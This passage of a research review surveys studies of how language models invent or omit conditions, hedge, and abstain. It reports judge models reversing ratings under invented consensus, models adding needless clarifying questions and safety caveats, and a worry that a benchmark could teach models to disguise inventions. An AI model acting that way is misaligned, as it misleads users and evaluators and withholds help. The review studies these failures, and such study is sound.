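The models rated the bare sentences as less sensible than people did. Llama's most common rating was 1 and Phi's was 2, whereas people used all seven ratings almost equally often. The models could write a context for many of these sentences but apparently didn't supply one when asked only for a rating. Olsen and Padó point out that the comparison isn't quite fair. People alternated between bare sentences and sentences with contexts, which may have prompted them to imagine contexts of their own, while the models received each request separately. Still, the result gives no reason to think that these models supply missing context too readily.

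### Filling gaps without being asked

Financial questions provide some evidence about what models do without such an instruction. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* studies Indian mutual funds, for which a question like "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" has several correct answers. Investors can buy the fund directly or through a distributor, and the two versions hold the same assets but charge different fees. Over the same three years, the direct version returned 14.72% a year and the distributor version 13.97%. The study uses the term "frame collapse" for an answer that adopts one reading of the question without establishing or stating it.

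In one experiment, a model had to work out how much an investor would receive for selling a holding in a debt fund, and it could look up the investor's profile. The correct answer was Rs. 536,350, because the investor lived outside India and the fund had to withhold tax. When the researchers deleted the investor's residency from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident of India in all 20 runs and never mentioned that the residency was missing.

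Another set of questions came from an investor who wrote "I have been investing... since 2021" and asked about returns. The wording suggests regular payments, but it doesn't rule out a single payment at the start. The study found 81 answers that assumed one reading without saying so, and all 81 assumed a single payment.

A model can keep a default assumption even when it has evidence against it. In one test with the residency restored, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked it up in all 15 runs but still repeated a calculation tool's figure for residents in 14. GPT-4.1 correctly stated the 30% withholding rate when asked, but it quoted the payout before tax in all 10 runs. Checking only whether a model had the relevant fact would miss these errors.

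These are silent assumptions, like assuming a small boat when answering "Yes, a truck is heavier", rather than invented conditions. The same study also found an error closer to invention, in which models made claims about the data that the data did not support. GPT-4.1 was asked for the net inflow into a category of funds and received a record with the value 84,955 under the name "growth". It replied that the net inflow was Rs. 84,955 crore (a crore is ten million). That value was a month's change in total assets, and the inflow was Rs. 29,329 crore.

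Records like this one misled the three models in the main test, all older, in 96 of 126 answers. When the record listed every candidate figure with a clear label, the same models made only 7 errors on the same questions. Removing the prompt's instruction to use any data provided did not reduce the mislabelling. Of 162 answers based on the ambiguous records, only one included a question to the user.

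Models were much better at mentioning alternatives that appeared in the prompt. When the prompt labelled both versions of a fund, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol pointed out the open choice in every answer that the study could classify reliably. The failures with missing facts also depended heavily on the model. The researchers chose Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 for that experiment because both had failed in exploratory runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, looked up the decisive fact unprompted and answered correctly in all 20 of their runs. The study shows how defaults can enter an answer, but its designers say it doesn't show how often they do.

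Two remedies for missing context had very different side effects. Requiring Gemini 3.1 Pro to enter the decisive fact before calculating made it look up that fact in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 when a tool description only mentioned it. The second remedy, a prompt that made a small open-weight model state what the question asked for and what each field measured, reduced wrong answers from 38 to 9 out of 53. However, questions put to the user rose from 1 to 33, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. As with the prompts that Xu tested for mixed verdicts, preventing one error made another form of caution too common.

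Datasets for conditional question answering, such as CondAmbigQA, could help to measure the opposite error, where a model states a condition that it should not have. A researcher could let a model answer CondAmbigQA's ambiguous questions freely and compare the conditions in its answers with those in the dataset, which cite Wikipedia passages. A condition that no passage supports might be invented, but the researcher would have to check it against other evidence because it could still be valid.

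### Whether a text supports a condition

A model that could tell which conditions a text supports could at least correct the conditions it invents. CondRelBench, a benchmark of conditional relations by Anuyah and colleagues, tests part of this ability. It takes a claim that holds under a stated condition and changes one element at a time, and the model must judge whether the source text supports each new version. The table shows these changes for a text reporting that a drug increases complications in elderly patients.

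| Change | Resulting claim | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| None | The drug increases complications in elderly patients | Supported |
| Condition replaced | The drug increases complications in patients with diabetes | Not Enough Evidence |
| Condition removed | The drug increases complications | Not Enough Evidence |
| Condition contradicted | The drug increases complications in young patients | Not Supported |
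| Relation contradicted | The drug reduces complications in elderly patients | Not Supported |

A replaced condition comes closest to an invented one, since the claim depends on something the text never mentions. But replaced and contradicted conditions can be hard to tell apart. A text about elderly patients may not mention young ones, and then "Not Enough Evidence" would be a reasonable answer to the fourth claim too.

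Anuyah and colleagues built such sets of claims from 3,000 artificial paragraphs, 200 biomedical papers and 695 Reddit posts. On the biomedical papers, Kimi-K2 correctly accepted 93% of the original claims but correctly labelled only 15% of the versions without the condition. It labelled every version of a claim correctly in only 3% of cases. The next table gives the share of correct labels on the Reddit posts for three models that received instructions and examples but no special training.

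| Model | Condition kept | Replaced | Removed | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 86% | 36% | 16% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 67% | 51% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84% | 33% | 37% | 86% |

Removing or replacing the condition caused far more errors than leaving it alone. The benchmark is designed to catch models that ignore conditions and accept the broader claims, but models also often erred by labelling these claims "Not Supported". Kimi-K2 called about 20% of the altered Reddit claims "Supported", counting replaced, removed and contradicted conditions together. Even if all of those errors were on claims without a condition, the model must still have answered "Not Supported" for about a quarter of such claims.

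After training on the artificial paragraphs, Qwen2.5 32B made mostly this second error. On new paragraphs of the same kind, it called fewer than one in a thousand altered claims "Supported". But it labelled only 9% of the replaced conditions and 12% of the removed ones correctly, because it rejected nearly all the others instead of saying that there wasn't enough evidence. It was overcommitting, much like the fact-checking models that take a side when the evidence is insufficient, though its false acceptance rate alone would make it look almost perfect.

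Much smaller models did better after relevant training. After training on similar claims, PubMedBERT, a model specialised in biomedical text, labelled every version correctly for 91% of the biomedical claims. Models can therefore learn the task, at least for conditions of a familiar type. But the three general models in the table aren't recent, and the benchmark gives each model a condition to judge. A model might recognise an unsupported condition in someone else's claim and still write one itself.

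### A premise that makes a problem solvable

Models also seem to question a made-up fact less when they can use it to answer a question. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gives the example of a passage that doesn't state how many settlements the Normans controlled. A model asked for the number replies that the passage doesn't give it, but when asked for the total number of inhabitants "given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants", it multiplies the two numbers and answers 4,800.

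Madiraju added an unsupported premise to school arithmetic problems. One problem, about a man called Jones, originally gave no price, and both altered versions asked for the total in dollars. When the added premise was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that there was no financial information and that it couldn't determine the total. When the premise was instead that he sells each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42 without comment.

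| Model | Said the question was unanswerable: useless → usable premise | Gave an answer: useless → usable premise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% → 55% | 37% → 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% → 47% | 47% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% → 74% | 19% → 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% → 79% | 23% → 49% |

(These rates are for premises about a person named in the problem, with 150 problems per rate. A response could do both, by objecting and then answering anyway.)

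The pattern was the same when the premise concerned someone the problem didn't mention, and every difference was statistically significant. Larger models objected more often, but all four objected less when the premise was usable. The measurements are fairly rough, because Madiraju classified responses by searching for phrases such as "cannot be determined" and checked only 40 by hand.

The strongest objection is that answering $42 may be reasonable. The user said "given that", and the prompt contained no instruction to reject premises missing from the original problem. A person would probably accept the price and do the sum. Madiraju concedes this and concludes more narrowly that whether a model checks a premise depends on whether the premise is useful to it. In the terms used for the parcel, the model reasoned from an assumption the user supplied rather than inventing one.

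That defence doesn't cover the cases where models attributed the user's premise to the passage. They sometimes began a calculation with "The passage states" and then quoted the made-up fact, turning a supposition into a false claim about the evidence. Madiraju reports that this happened but not how often.

It also doesn't cover a test in which the model continued a partly worked solution. Madiraju either deleted a number from the working or replaced it with a wrong one. The model could have detected the wrong number by checking it against the problem. When the change came late in the solution, Gemma-4-E2B still reached the correct answer 98% of the time after a deletion but only 35% of the time after a replacement. It seems to have detected missing numbers and recalculated them, but continued from wrong ones. It objected in only 34% of all the solutions with a wrong number.

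Madiraju told the same model to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly labelled "reject" fell from 30% to 5%. Madiraju tested only one prompt on one small model, so better instructions might still help.

Madiraju's study and *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* also used models as judges. When Madiraju inserted a made-up fact into a worked solution, the largest judge, Gemma-4-26B, marked the solution invalid 29% of the time, and the smaller judges did so 1% to 21% of the time. In the financial study, GPT-6.1 Sol approved 42 of 52 answers that adopted one reading of a vague question without saying so, even though it had the data and a description of each field. Those answers fit the questions as worded, so the judge may have followed its instructions correctly.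 A judge meant to find unstated or unsupported conditions probably needs explicit instructions to look for them.

### Probable but irrelevant conditions

A condition can also be useless because it has no bearing on the verdict. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" is probably true, since most televisions work, but the socks are irrelevant. Under the material reading of "if", adding such a condition makes a claim more likely to be true. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) tested whether models find such conditionals acceptable.

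The study used 144 conditionals about 12 everyday situations. The condition supported the outcome in some, counted against it in others, and was irrelevant in the rest. Four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families rated each conditional from 0 to 100 for acceptability and for probability. In a separate task, they estimated how probable the outcome was, supposing the condition held. If the models' ratings of the conditionals depended only on probability, these estimates would predict them whether or not the condition was relevant.

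Relevance also affected the ratings of most models. After controlling for estimated probability, Qwen 2.5 72B rated conditionals with a supporting condition about 30 points higher than those with an irrelevant one. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which rated the two kinds within about a point of each other and followed probability closely when its prompt contained no worked examples. The difference grew to 19 points with three examples and to 31 with step-by-step reasoning, so the model could take relevance into account but did not do so by default.

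Orth and colleagues compared these ratings with people's ratings from an earlier psychology experiment. The models showed broadly the same tendencies as people but combined probability and relevance less consistently, and the larger models weren't reliably closer to people than the smaller ones.

These models date from 2024 and were rating sentences someone else had written. Most of them recognised that the socks were irrelevant, so if such a model adds an irrelevant condition to its own answer, it is probably not because it can't recognise irrelevance at all. But recognising relevance wouldn't stop a model from inventing a second parcel, because the parcel is highly relevant to whether both statements are true, even though nothing suggests it exists.

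### Research hypotheses with conditions

Models may also judge a claim less accurately when it contains a condition. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether 719 hypotheses from business research were true or false, and compared its answers with the published findings. They tested each hypothesis ten times on GPT-3.5 in 2024 and ten times on GPT-5 mini in 2025.

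The hypotheses were of three types. A main effect is a simple claim, for example that emotional advertising makes people more willing to buy. A mediation hypothesis adds how the effect comes about, for example by increasing trust. A moderation hypothesis adds a condition the effect depends on, for example that it is stronger among loyal customers. ChatGPT was right in an average of 9.3 out of ten attempts for mediation, 8.2 for main effects and 7.4 for moderation. Cicek and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with conditional reasoning.

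There is a simpler explanation for at least part of this difference. GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time overall but only 16.4% of the time when the research had not supported the hypothesis, so it answered "true" to almost everything. If *s* is the share of hypotheses that the research supported, then even a model that was always right about those would have an overall accuracy of

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.164.

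For the model's accuracy to reach 80%, *s*, the share of hypotheses that are true, must be at least 76%. Someone who answered "true" every time would therefore have scored at least 76%. Cicek and colleagues estimate the model's chance-adjusted accuracy at 60%, but they assume that a guess is right half the time. Because so many hypotheses are true and the model answers "true" so often, κ can be no higher than about 0.23.

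If a model has this habit, its accuracy on each type of hypothesis mostly reflects how often the research supported that type. Moderation hypotheses may fail more often than the other two types, because showing that an effect depends on something is harder than showing that the effect exists. The reported comparison doesn't separate supported from unsupported hypotheses within each type, so the lower score for moderation could come from the studies' results rather than from any difficulty the model has with conditions.

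## Hedging in free text: what calibration studies measure

Most people ask a model a question and let it answer in its own words instead of giving it a list of verdicts to choose from. Researchers who study such answers usually want to know whether the wording shows readers when an answer is likely to be wrong. They count hedge words, rate whole answers for hedging, ask the model how confident it is, or compare its wording with its accuracy. These methods aren't designed to find invented conditions, and most would miss one that the model mentions confidently, such as a second parcel.

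### Counting hedge words

The simplest method is to list words that weaken a claim, count them in each answer, and divide by the answer's length. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) used four separate lists because hedge words have different functions. For example, "could" weakens a claim, while "however" may only introduce a counterargument.

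Nine models each gave verdicts, with reasons, on 200 moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. For each verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote critical questions suited to the type of argument the model had made. The model answered them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored its defence. Two of the scores were for grounds (whether each answer gave adequate reasons) and sufficiency (whether the defence as a whole dealt with the questions). The table compares the wording of low-scoring defences with that of all the others.

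| Kind of qualification | Examples | Low grounds vs others | Low sufficiency vs others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal words | might, could, perhaps | 13.4 vs 8.8 | 12.6 vs 8.7 |
| First-person doubt | I think, unclear | 27.1% vs 18.7% | 34.4% vs 17.5% |
| Contrast | however, although | 2.4 vs 2.2 | 1.6 vs 2.3 |
| Frequency and scope | usually, depends, in some cases | 2.1 vs 2.1 | 2.1 vs 2.1 |

(Figures for first-person doubt are the share of defences with at least one such phrase. The others are words per 1,000.)

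Low-scoring defences contained about 50% more modal words and were more likely to express doubt in the first person. Words from the list that includes "depends" made almost no difference.

The judges also scored how stable the model's position remained under questioning. Stability correlated with grounds (rank correlation 0.27) and more strongly with sufficiency (0.49). Henselmans and colleagues report no direct correlation between stability and the word lists, so their evidence links hedge words to unstable commitment only through the other two scores. Each judge gave all its scores for a defence at once, so its general impression of the defence could explain part of these correlations.

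The models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of scored defences. More often, they narrowed the original claim. They had been free to give a conditional verdict from the start, and according to the researchers, their scores fell because they added conditions after the critical questions. A condition added at that point might be a sensible concession or an invention that protects the verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that their scoring doesn't separate the two.

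Word counts can also make an answer that invents a parcel look more committed than one that openly supposes it. "Both are true: one parcel came on Tuesday and another on Thursday" contains no word from any of the four lists, while "If there were two parcels, both statements could be true" contains one, "could". The counts describe the tone of these answers accurately but don't help find the invention. The lists also leave out "if" and "unless", and they include "depends" but not "depending", so they would miss many conditional answers.

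### Rating hedging from 1 to 5

A person or a judge model can instead read the whole answer and rate how much it hedges, which can catch an answer that discusses both sides at length without using any listed word. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, rates answers to political prompts from 1 (most direct) to 5 (most hedged). It tested whether judge models keep their ratings when challenged, so its results show how stable the ratings are, not how much the answers hedged.

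Nine models first rated the answers without pressure. The researchers then challenged each rating over up to ten turns. Some challenges followed a script, such as a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. In the strongest challenges, another model read the conversation and wrote new arguments as it went. A rating counted as changed if it moved by at least two points on the five-point scale or switched labels on the two-label scale.

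| Pressure on the judge | Changed, two labels | Changed, 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 12% | 13% |
| Counterargument | 30% | 11% |
| Appeal to expert authority | 39% | 16% |
| Invented consensus of reviewers | 54% | 32% |
| All four in turn | 48% | 31% |
| Another model arguing back | 64% | 72% |

Across all the study's tasks, repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. The judge models also differed greatly in how often they kept their hedging ratings under pressure. With two labels, GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its ratings on average across the six kinds of pressure, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 12.5%. On the five-point scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96% and GPT-5 kept 24%.

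The researchers measured these rates on prompts they chose because judges were likely to be uncertain about them, so ratings of ordinary answers may be steadier. The hedging task has no gold labels, so nobody can tell whether the new ratings were better or worse than the old ones. On tasks with gold labels, pressure moved verdicts away from the correct label much more often than towards it.

A rating that moves from 2 to 4 because of a made-up consensus is an unreliable basis for fine comparisons between models, although most researchers won't see the problem in this extreme form because few argue with their judge models. Even a perfectly stable judge would probably give the invented second parcel a 1, since "both are true" is a direct answer. To detect the invention, researchers would need to ask the judge separately whether the answer relies on unsupported facts, and give it the evidence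 to check.

### Asking for a confidence figure

Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is, from 0 to 100%. *Jagged Judges* describes two alternatives. Researchers can ask the same question many times and treat the share of matching answers as the model's confidence, or they can read the probability the model assigns to its verdict, though many companies no longer reveal these probabilities. Citing earlier work, the paper reports that stated confidence and repeated answers both tend to be overconfident, as Xu's panel was when it wrongly took a side.

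For conditional answers, it also matters what the confidence figure refers to. A model should be 100% confident that "if one parcel came on Tuesday and another on Thursday, both statements are true", even if there was only one parcel. If the researcher asked separately how likely a second parcel was, a well-calibrated model would give a low figure, which would show that the condition was a guess. A single figure for the whole answer might not show this.

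Asking a model the same question several times might also expose some inventions. If it explains the conflicting dates with a second parcel in one run and a failed delivery attempt in the next, the variation suggests that it is making up the explanation. But a second parcel is such an obvious explanation that a model might suggest it every time, and the agreement would then look like confidence.

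### Comparing wording with accuracy

Hedges are most useful when they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested this on five models with open weights: gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B and two versions of Google's Gemma (3 27B and 4 31B). The experiment had four steps:

1. Take 142 factual questions and write a second version of each that leaves out the person or thing it is about. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"
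2. Put both versions to each model, with the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely".
3. Mark each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention, using the same answer key for both versions.
4. Label the wording of each answer hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally", or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely").

The models answered 98.3% of complete questions. When questions were underspecified, they asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time, and the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Some answers marked wrong would be right if the question meant someone or something else. For example, "Sioux" is correct if the chief is Sitting Bull, but the answer key lists only "Apache". The models still matched the key in 48% of their attempts, perhaps because many of the shortened questions contained enough information to identify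 the intended answer, or because the models recognised them from the public datasets they came from.

Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge. Some of these may still have sounded uncertain, because "most likely the Sioux" would count as qualified and therefore as unhedged. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used assertive wording. The instruction to be concise probably made the models less likely to hedge or state their assumptions.

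Hedges did carry some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Sadi and colleagues use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the wording separates wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is more hedged than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

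The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. With only two levels, hedged and unhedged, the AUROC would be

0.247 × 0.889 + ½ × (0.247 × 0.111 + 0.753 × 0.889) ≈ 0.57.

The published score, which uses all three levels, is 0.56. About 70% of the random pairs are ties, mostly because neither answer has a hedge, so the low score reflects how rarely the models hedged. Readers have some reason to be more careful when they see a hedge, but they can infer little from its absence.

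The models hedged wrong answers only slightly more often when the question was underspecified (27.3%) than when it was complete (22.3%), and the difference could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to underspecified questions (5.7%) first stated an assumed referent or noted the missing context. This count comes from a search for fixed strings, so it may have missed other wordings.

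Of these measures, this comes closest to counting stated assumptions, but it doesn't distinguish between the other kinds of answer. "The Apache" leaves the assumed referent unstated, while "Geronimo was an Apache" includes one as though the question had named him, which is much like inventing a condition. The study has no separate figures for the two. Its scoring also wouldn't reveal an invented condition, because an answer that matched the key would count as correct whatever the model had added to reach it.

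The models' answers to opinion questions also became less balanced when researchers removed information from the questions. In an exploratory analysis, raters judged 67.8% of answers to complete questions balanced, compared with 27.0% of answers to underspecified ones. Requests for clarification may account for part of this drop. Still, the drop doesn't support the idea that models present more sides when they know less about what the user means.

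### What the preregistered tests establish

Sadi and colleagues registered four hypotheses before scoring any answers, so they could not choose predictions to fit the results. The first was that error rates would be at least 15 percentage points higher for underspecified specialist questions than for complete general ones, and the difference was 38.2 points. But this comparison mixes the effect of the missing information with the difficulty of the subject. The paired questions isolate the effect of the missing information better. In 469 cases, a model answered both versions of a question. It answered only the complete version correctly in 97 of these cases and only the underspecified version correctly in 20.

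They also predicted that models would sound sure of themselves when wrong, and they treat the 75.3% as confirmation. But the registered wording set no threshold, and the models hedged significantly more when wrong than when right. A third prediction was that every model would fail specialist questions at least 10 points more often than general ones. This held, with gaps of 21 to 25 points, though many of the specialist questions came from a dataset designed to trick models.

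The last hypothesis, about the user's identity, was only partly right. Models chose pronouns that matched stereotypes about occupations, but their answers to self-described physicians were as long as those to patients. They also didn't give experts significantly fewer safety caveats than they gave anonymous users. When users stated no identity, 90.8% of answers to harmless questions about safety still contained a caveat. The models seldom hedged when they got a fact wrong but routinely added warnings when the topic seemed to call for them, so a count of caveats can reflect the topic more than the model's uncertainty.

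Both raters initially marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and an audit assisted by an AI model later changed 247 labels to abstentions. The raters agreed only moderately about hedging at first (κ = 0.498), but they agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again. Perfect agreement is unusual for a judgment about tone, and may mean the raters ended up applying something close to a word list.

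### Consistent wording can still be badly calibrated

A model that answered "it depends" to every question would be perfectly consistent but uninformative. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) measured consistency and calibration separately by asking nine models to put numerical predictions into words. Each model received 100 simulated estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. It then chose one of seven phrases for the event's likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the prediction's uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

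Consistency meant choosing the same phrase when given the same prompt again. Calibration meant using stronger phrases for larger quantities, with a deduction for phrases the model never used. This is looser than the usual definition of calibration, a match between confidence and accuracy, because a model can put the phrases in the right order while attaching them to the wrong numbers.

GPT-5.4 scored a perfect 1.0 for consistency on both tasks. Its calibration was 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no other model did better on uncertainty. All nine models tended to choose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" no matter how spread out the estimates were. Giving them the correct summary figures didn't help, which suggests that they had trouble choosing the words, not doing the arithmetic.

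The low uncertainty scores may be partly due to the experiment's design. The standard deviation of the estimates, calculated from the published settings, ranged from under 1 to about 7 percentage points. None of these predictions was very uncertain, so there was little reason to call any of them "completely uncertain", but a model's score fell if it never used the phrase. The scores also depend on how uncertainty is measured, since GPT-5.4's rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used the variance of the estimates instead of the sample size behind them. They also note that some of the moderate wording could be appropriate restraint.

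The models could reply only with phrases from the lists, so they could not invent conditions. The test does show why asking a question several times isn't enough. A model can give the same answer every time because it uses the same moderate phrase, or attaches the same condition, whatever the comparison.

### When several answers count as an abstention

Some benchmarks reward a model for recognising that it can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that contain questions a model should answer and more than 35,000 that it shouldn't answer definitively. One of the latter is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't stated. A judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each question and answer and decides whether the answer is an abstention.

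The benchmark defines abstention more broadly than declining to answer or asking for missing information. For an underspecified question, the judge's instructions also accept "a well-rounded statement that includes multiple perspectives". For an ambiguous one, they accept an answer for each possible meaning, provided the model acknowledges the ambiguity. Under these instructions, the accuracy of the answer doesn't matter.

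This is sensible for the dog, where "It depends on her weight: multiply it by 5 mg" is more useful than "I don't know" and the condition is sound. But the same rules could accept an invented condition. Suppose a user has two notes about a parcel, one giving the delivery date as Tuesday and the other as Thursday, and asks which is true. The table shows how the instructions seem to apply to four replies, and how many words in each reply come from the four lists that Henselmans and colleagues used.

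| Reply | Listed hedge words | Abstention? | Status of the second parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are true. One parcel came on Tuesday and another on Thursday." | 0 | No | Invented |
| "It depends on which parcel you mean. The first came on Tuesday and the second on Thursday." | 1 | Yes | Invented |
| "If there were two parcels, both statements could be true." | 1 | Probably | Stated assumption |
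| "I can't tell from these notes." | 0 | Yes | Not mentioned |

The first two replies include the same invented parcel, but only the second is likely to pass, because it presents the question as ambiguous and answers each version. A model trained to do well on this test could therefore learn to present its inventions as alternatives. This prediction is based on reading the judge's instructions, and a real judge might decide differently. The judge's verdicts matched human labels for 88% of a sample of answers, but those labels record whether an answer abstained, not whether its conditions had any support. The instructions also state whether abstention was the right response to the question, which might make the judge more lenient towards doubtful cases.

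The benchmark does catch invented conditions that lead to a single definite answer. A model that assumed the dog weighed 10 kg and gave a dose would fail. Kirichenko and colleagues report that reasoning models often hallucinated missing context in this way, but they give examples rather than a count. Two models given extra reasoning training abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, when only their final answers were judged.

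Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked the Tülu 3 models through successive stages of post-training. Abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply in the first stage, when the model learned to imitate example answers. In a later stage, the developers rewarded the model for answers that a program could verify as correct, and abstention fell again across the whole benchmark. This later drop is what one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument about right-or-wrong grading. That argument does not explain the earlier drop, but Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples may have included few questions with missing context.

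These tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the scoring rule matters for any model. A stricter rule could still give credit for answering each possible meaning but require that the question or some evidence support every condition.

### Chatbots answering the public

Evidence from chatbots in everyday use points to the opposite error, leaving out conditions that apply. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. People scored the answers on five criteria, including factual accuracy, consistency, and transparency about uncertainty and sources. Many answers were accurate, but where rules differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom, several models presented the rule for one part of the country as if it applied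 everywhere.

A correct answer to such a question is a conditional verdict, and anyone can look up the condition. The models left the condition out and took a side, which resembles the overcommitment in the fact-checking experiments more than a habit of answering "it depends". The study used only 22 questions, several of them chosen because they are contested or change over time, so it can't show how often chatbots do this in general.

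TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. It also describes some of the errors. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini's figure of 12,210 arrivals by small boat in the first half of 2026 wrongly included 1 August, because it had subtracted July's arrivals from a total that ran to that date. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet.

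Checkers like these could find an invented condition because they compare an answer's claims with evidence as well as judging its tone, but they would still have to record it separately from other factual errors. One of the 22 questions, which asked when England last won a major football trophy, shows why. Several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others, and the women's team won the European Championship in both years. An answer that gave 2025 for the women and 1966 for the men would be entirely true, but it would add a condition that the question doesn't contain.

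## What reasoning traces and internal signals show

Checking an answer against evidence can show that a condition has no support, but not whether the model derived its verdict from the condition or added the condition afterwards to justify the verdict. Either process could produce exactly the same answer, such as "Both are true: one parcel came on Tuesday and another on Thursday", where the second parcel is the unsupported condition.

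Preventing invented conditions depends on whether the condition caused the verdict or the model added it afterwards. A reason caused a verdict, in the sense used here, if the verdict would have been different without it. If the condition caused the verdict, checking it before the model gives a verdict should prevent the mistake. If the model added it afterwards, the check would remove the second parcel, but the model might replace it with a failed delivery attempt. Telling these cases apart usually requires changing something and observing the result, because reading the answer carefully isn't enough.

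### Why a fluent explanation does not settle the question

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts to test how easily models change their moral verdicts. In one, a man asked a Reddit forum whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the same three blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said he was "overstepping boundaries" and being "paternalistic".

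That is a reasonable criticism, but he had done the same things in the original post, so his conduct can't explain why the verdict changed. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and models sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. Still, the case shows how an explanation can fit the facts but omit what changed the verdict.

Most language models write from left to right, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't have influenced it. The model might have computed something like the explanation internally before writing the verdict, but the written explanation isn't evidence that it did. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation first, 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts changed, compared with about 8% when models judged the same post again. The share of verdicts that blamed everyone or no one rose from 15.2% to 20.5%, though the size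 of this rise is uncertain because the published shares for the explanation-first prompt don't add up to 100%. Writing an explanation first therefore seems to affect the verdict, and may make an uncommitted one somewhat more likely.

Removing the list of verdicts had a larger effect. When models received only the post, 21% of their responses gave no verdict, compared with 0.2% when they had to explain and then choose a label. This fits the expectation that models commit less in free text, but the model that classified these responses used the "no verdict" label about twice as often as human annotators did.

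Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models' explanations are "verdict-conditioned rationalizations" because the explanations' moral vocabulary and tone of confidence shift when the layout of the prompt changes. But the verdicts shift too, and an explanation that had caused a verdict would also change with it, so we can't tell from this pattern alone whether the explanations cause the verdicts or rationalize them.

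### Traces that sound undecided

Reasoning models write a trace, a passage of working, before their final answer. A trace comes before the verdict, so it could have influenced it. To see how traces compare with final explanations, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 9,831 traces from three models and counted words such as "might", "perhaps" and "seems" per 100 words. They also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge two features of each trace:

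- Early commitment meant leaning towards a verdict in the first third of the analysis, before giving both sides balanced consideration. An opening summary of the post did not count as analysis.
- Strong verification meant reconsidering the verdict in a way that could plausibly have changed it.

| Model | Hedging in the final explanation, relative to the trace | Early commitment | Strong verification |
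|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% lower | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 34% lower | 55.1% | 21.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 31% lower | 68.4% | 14.0% |

(The paper's text calls QwQ-32B's drop in hedging the largest, but by its own figures DeepSeek R1's is larger.)

Overall, models committed early in 58.3% of traces. QwQ-32B hedged most, with 3.91 hedges per 100 words, but it also committed early most often and had the lowest rate of strong verification. Its traces cycled through alternatives with phrases such as "but wait", and most of this reconsideration was superficial. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call this mismatch a "surface-substance gap". Hedges in a trace often don't mean that the model is still undecided.

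The measure of early commitment has some support, because people who read only the opening of 99 traces agreed with Gemini on 87% of them (κ = 0.71). This check matters because Gemini's instructions included the final verdict, which could have made a neutral opening look like a commitment. The figures for verification are less certain, because the paper reports some verification in 45.8% of traces in one place and 85.6% in another. Early commitment also doesn't prove that the rest of a trace is after-the-fact justification. Some posts are easy to judge, and a model might reach the right verdict quickly for reasons it explains later.

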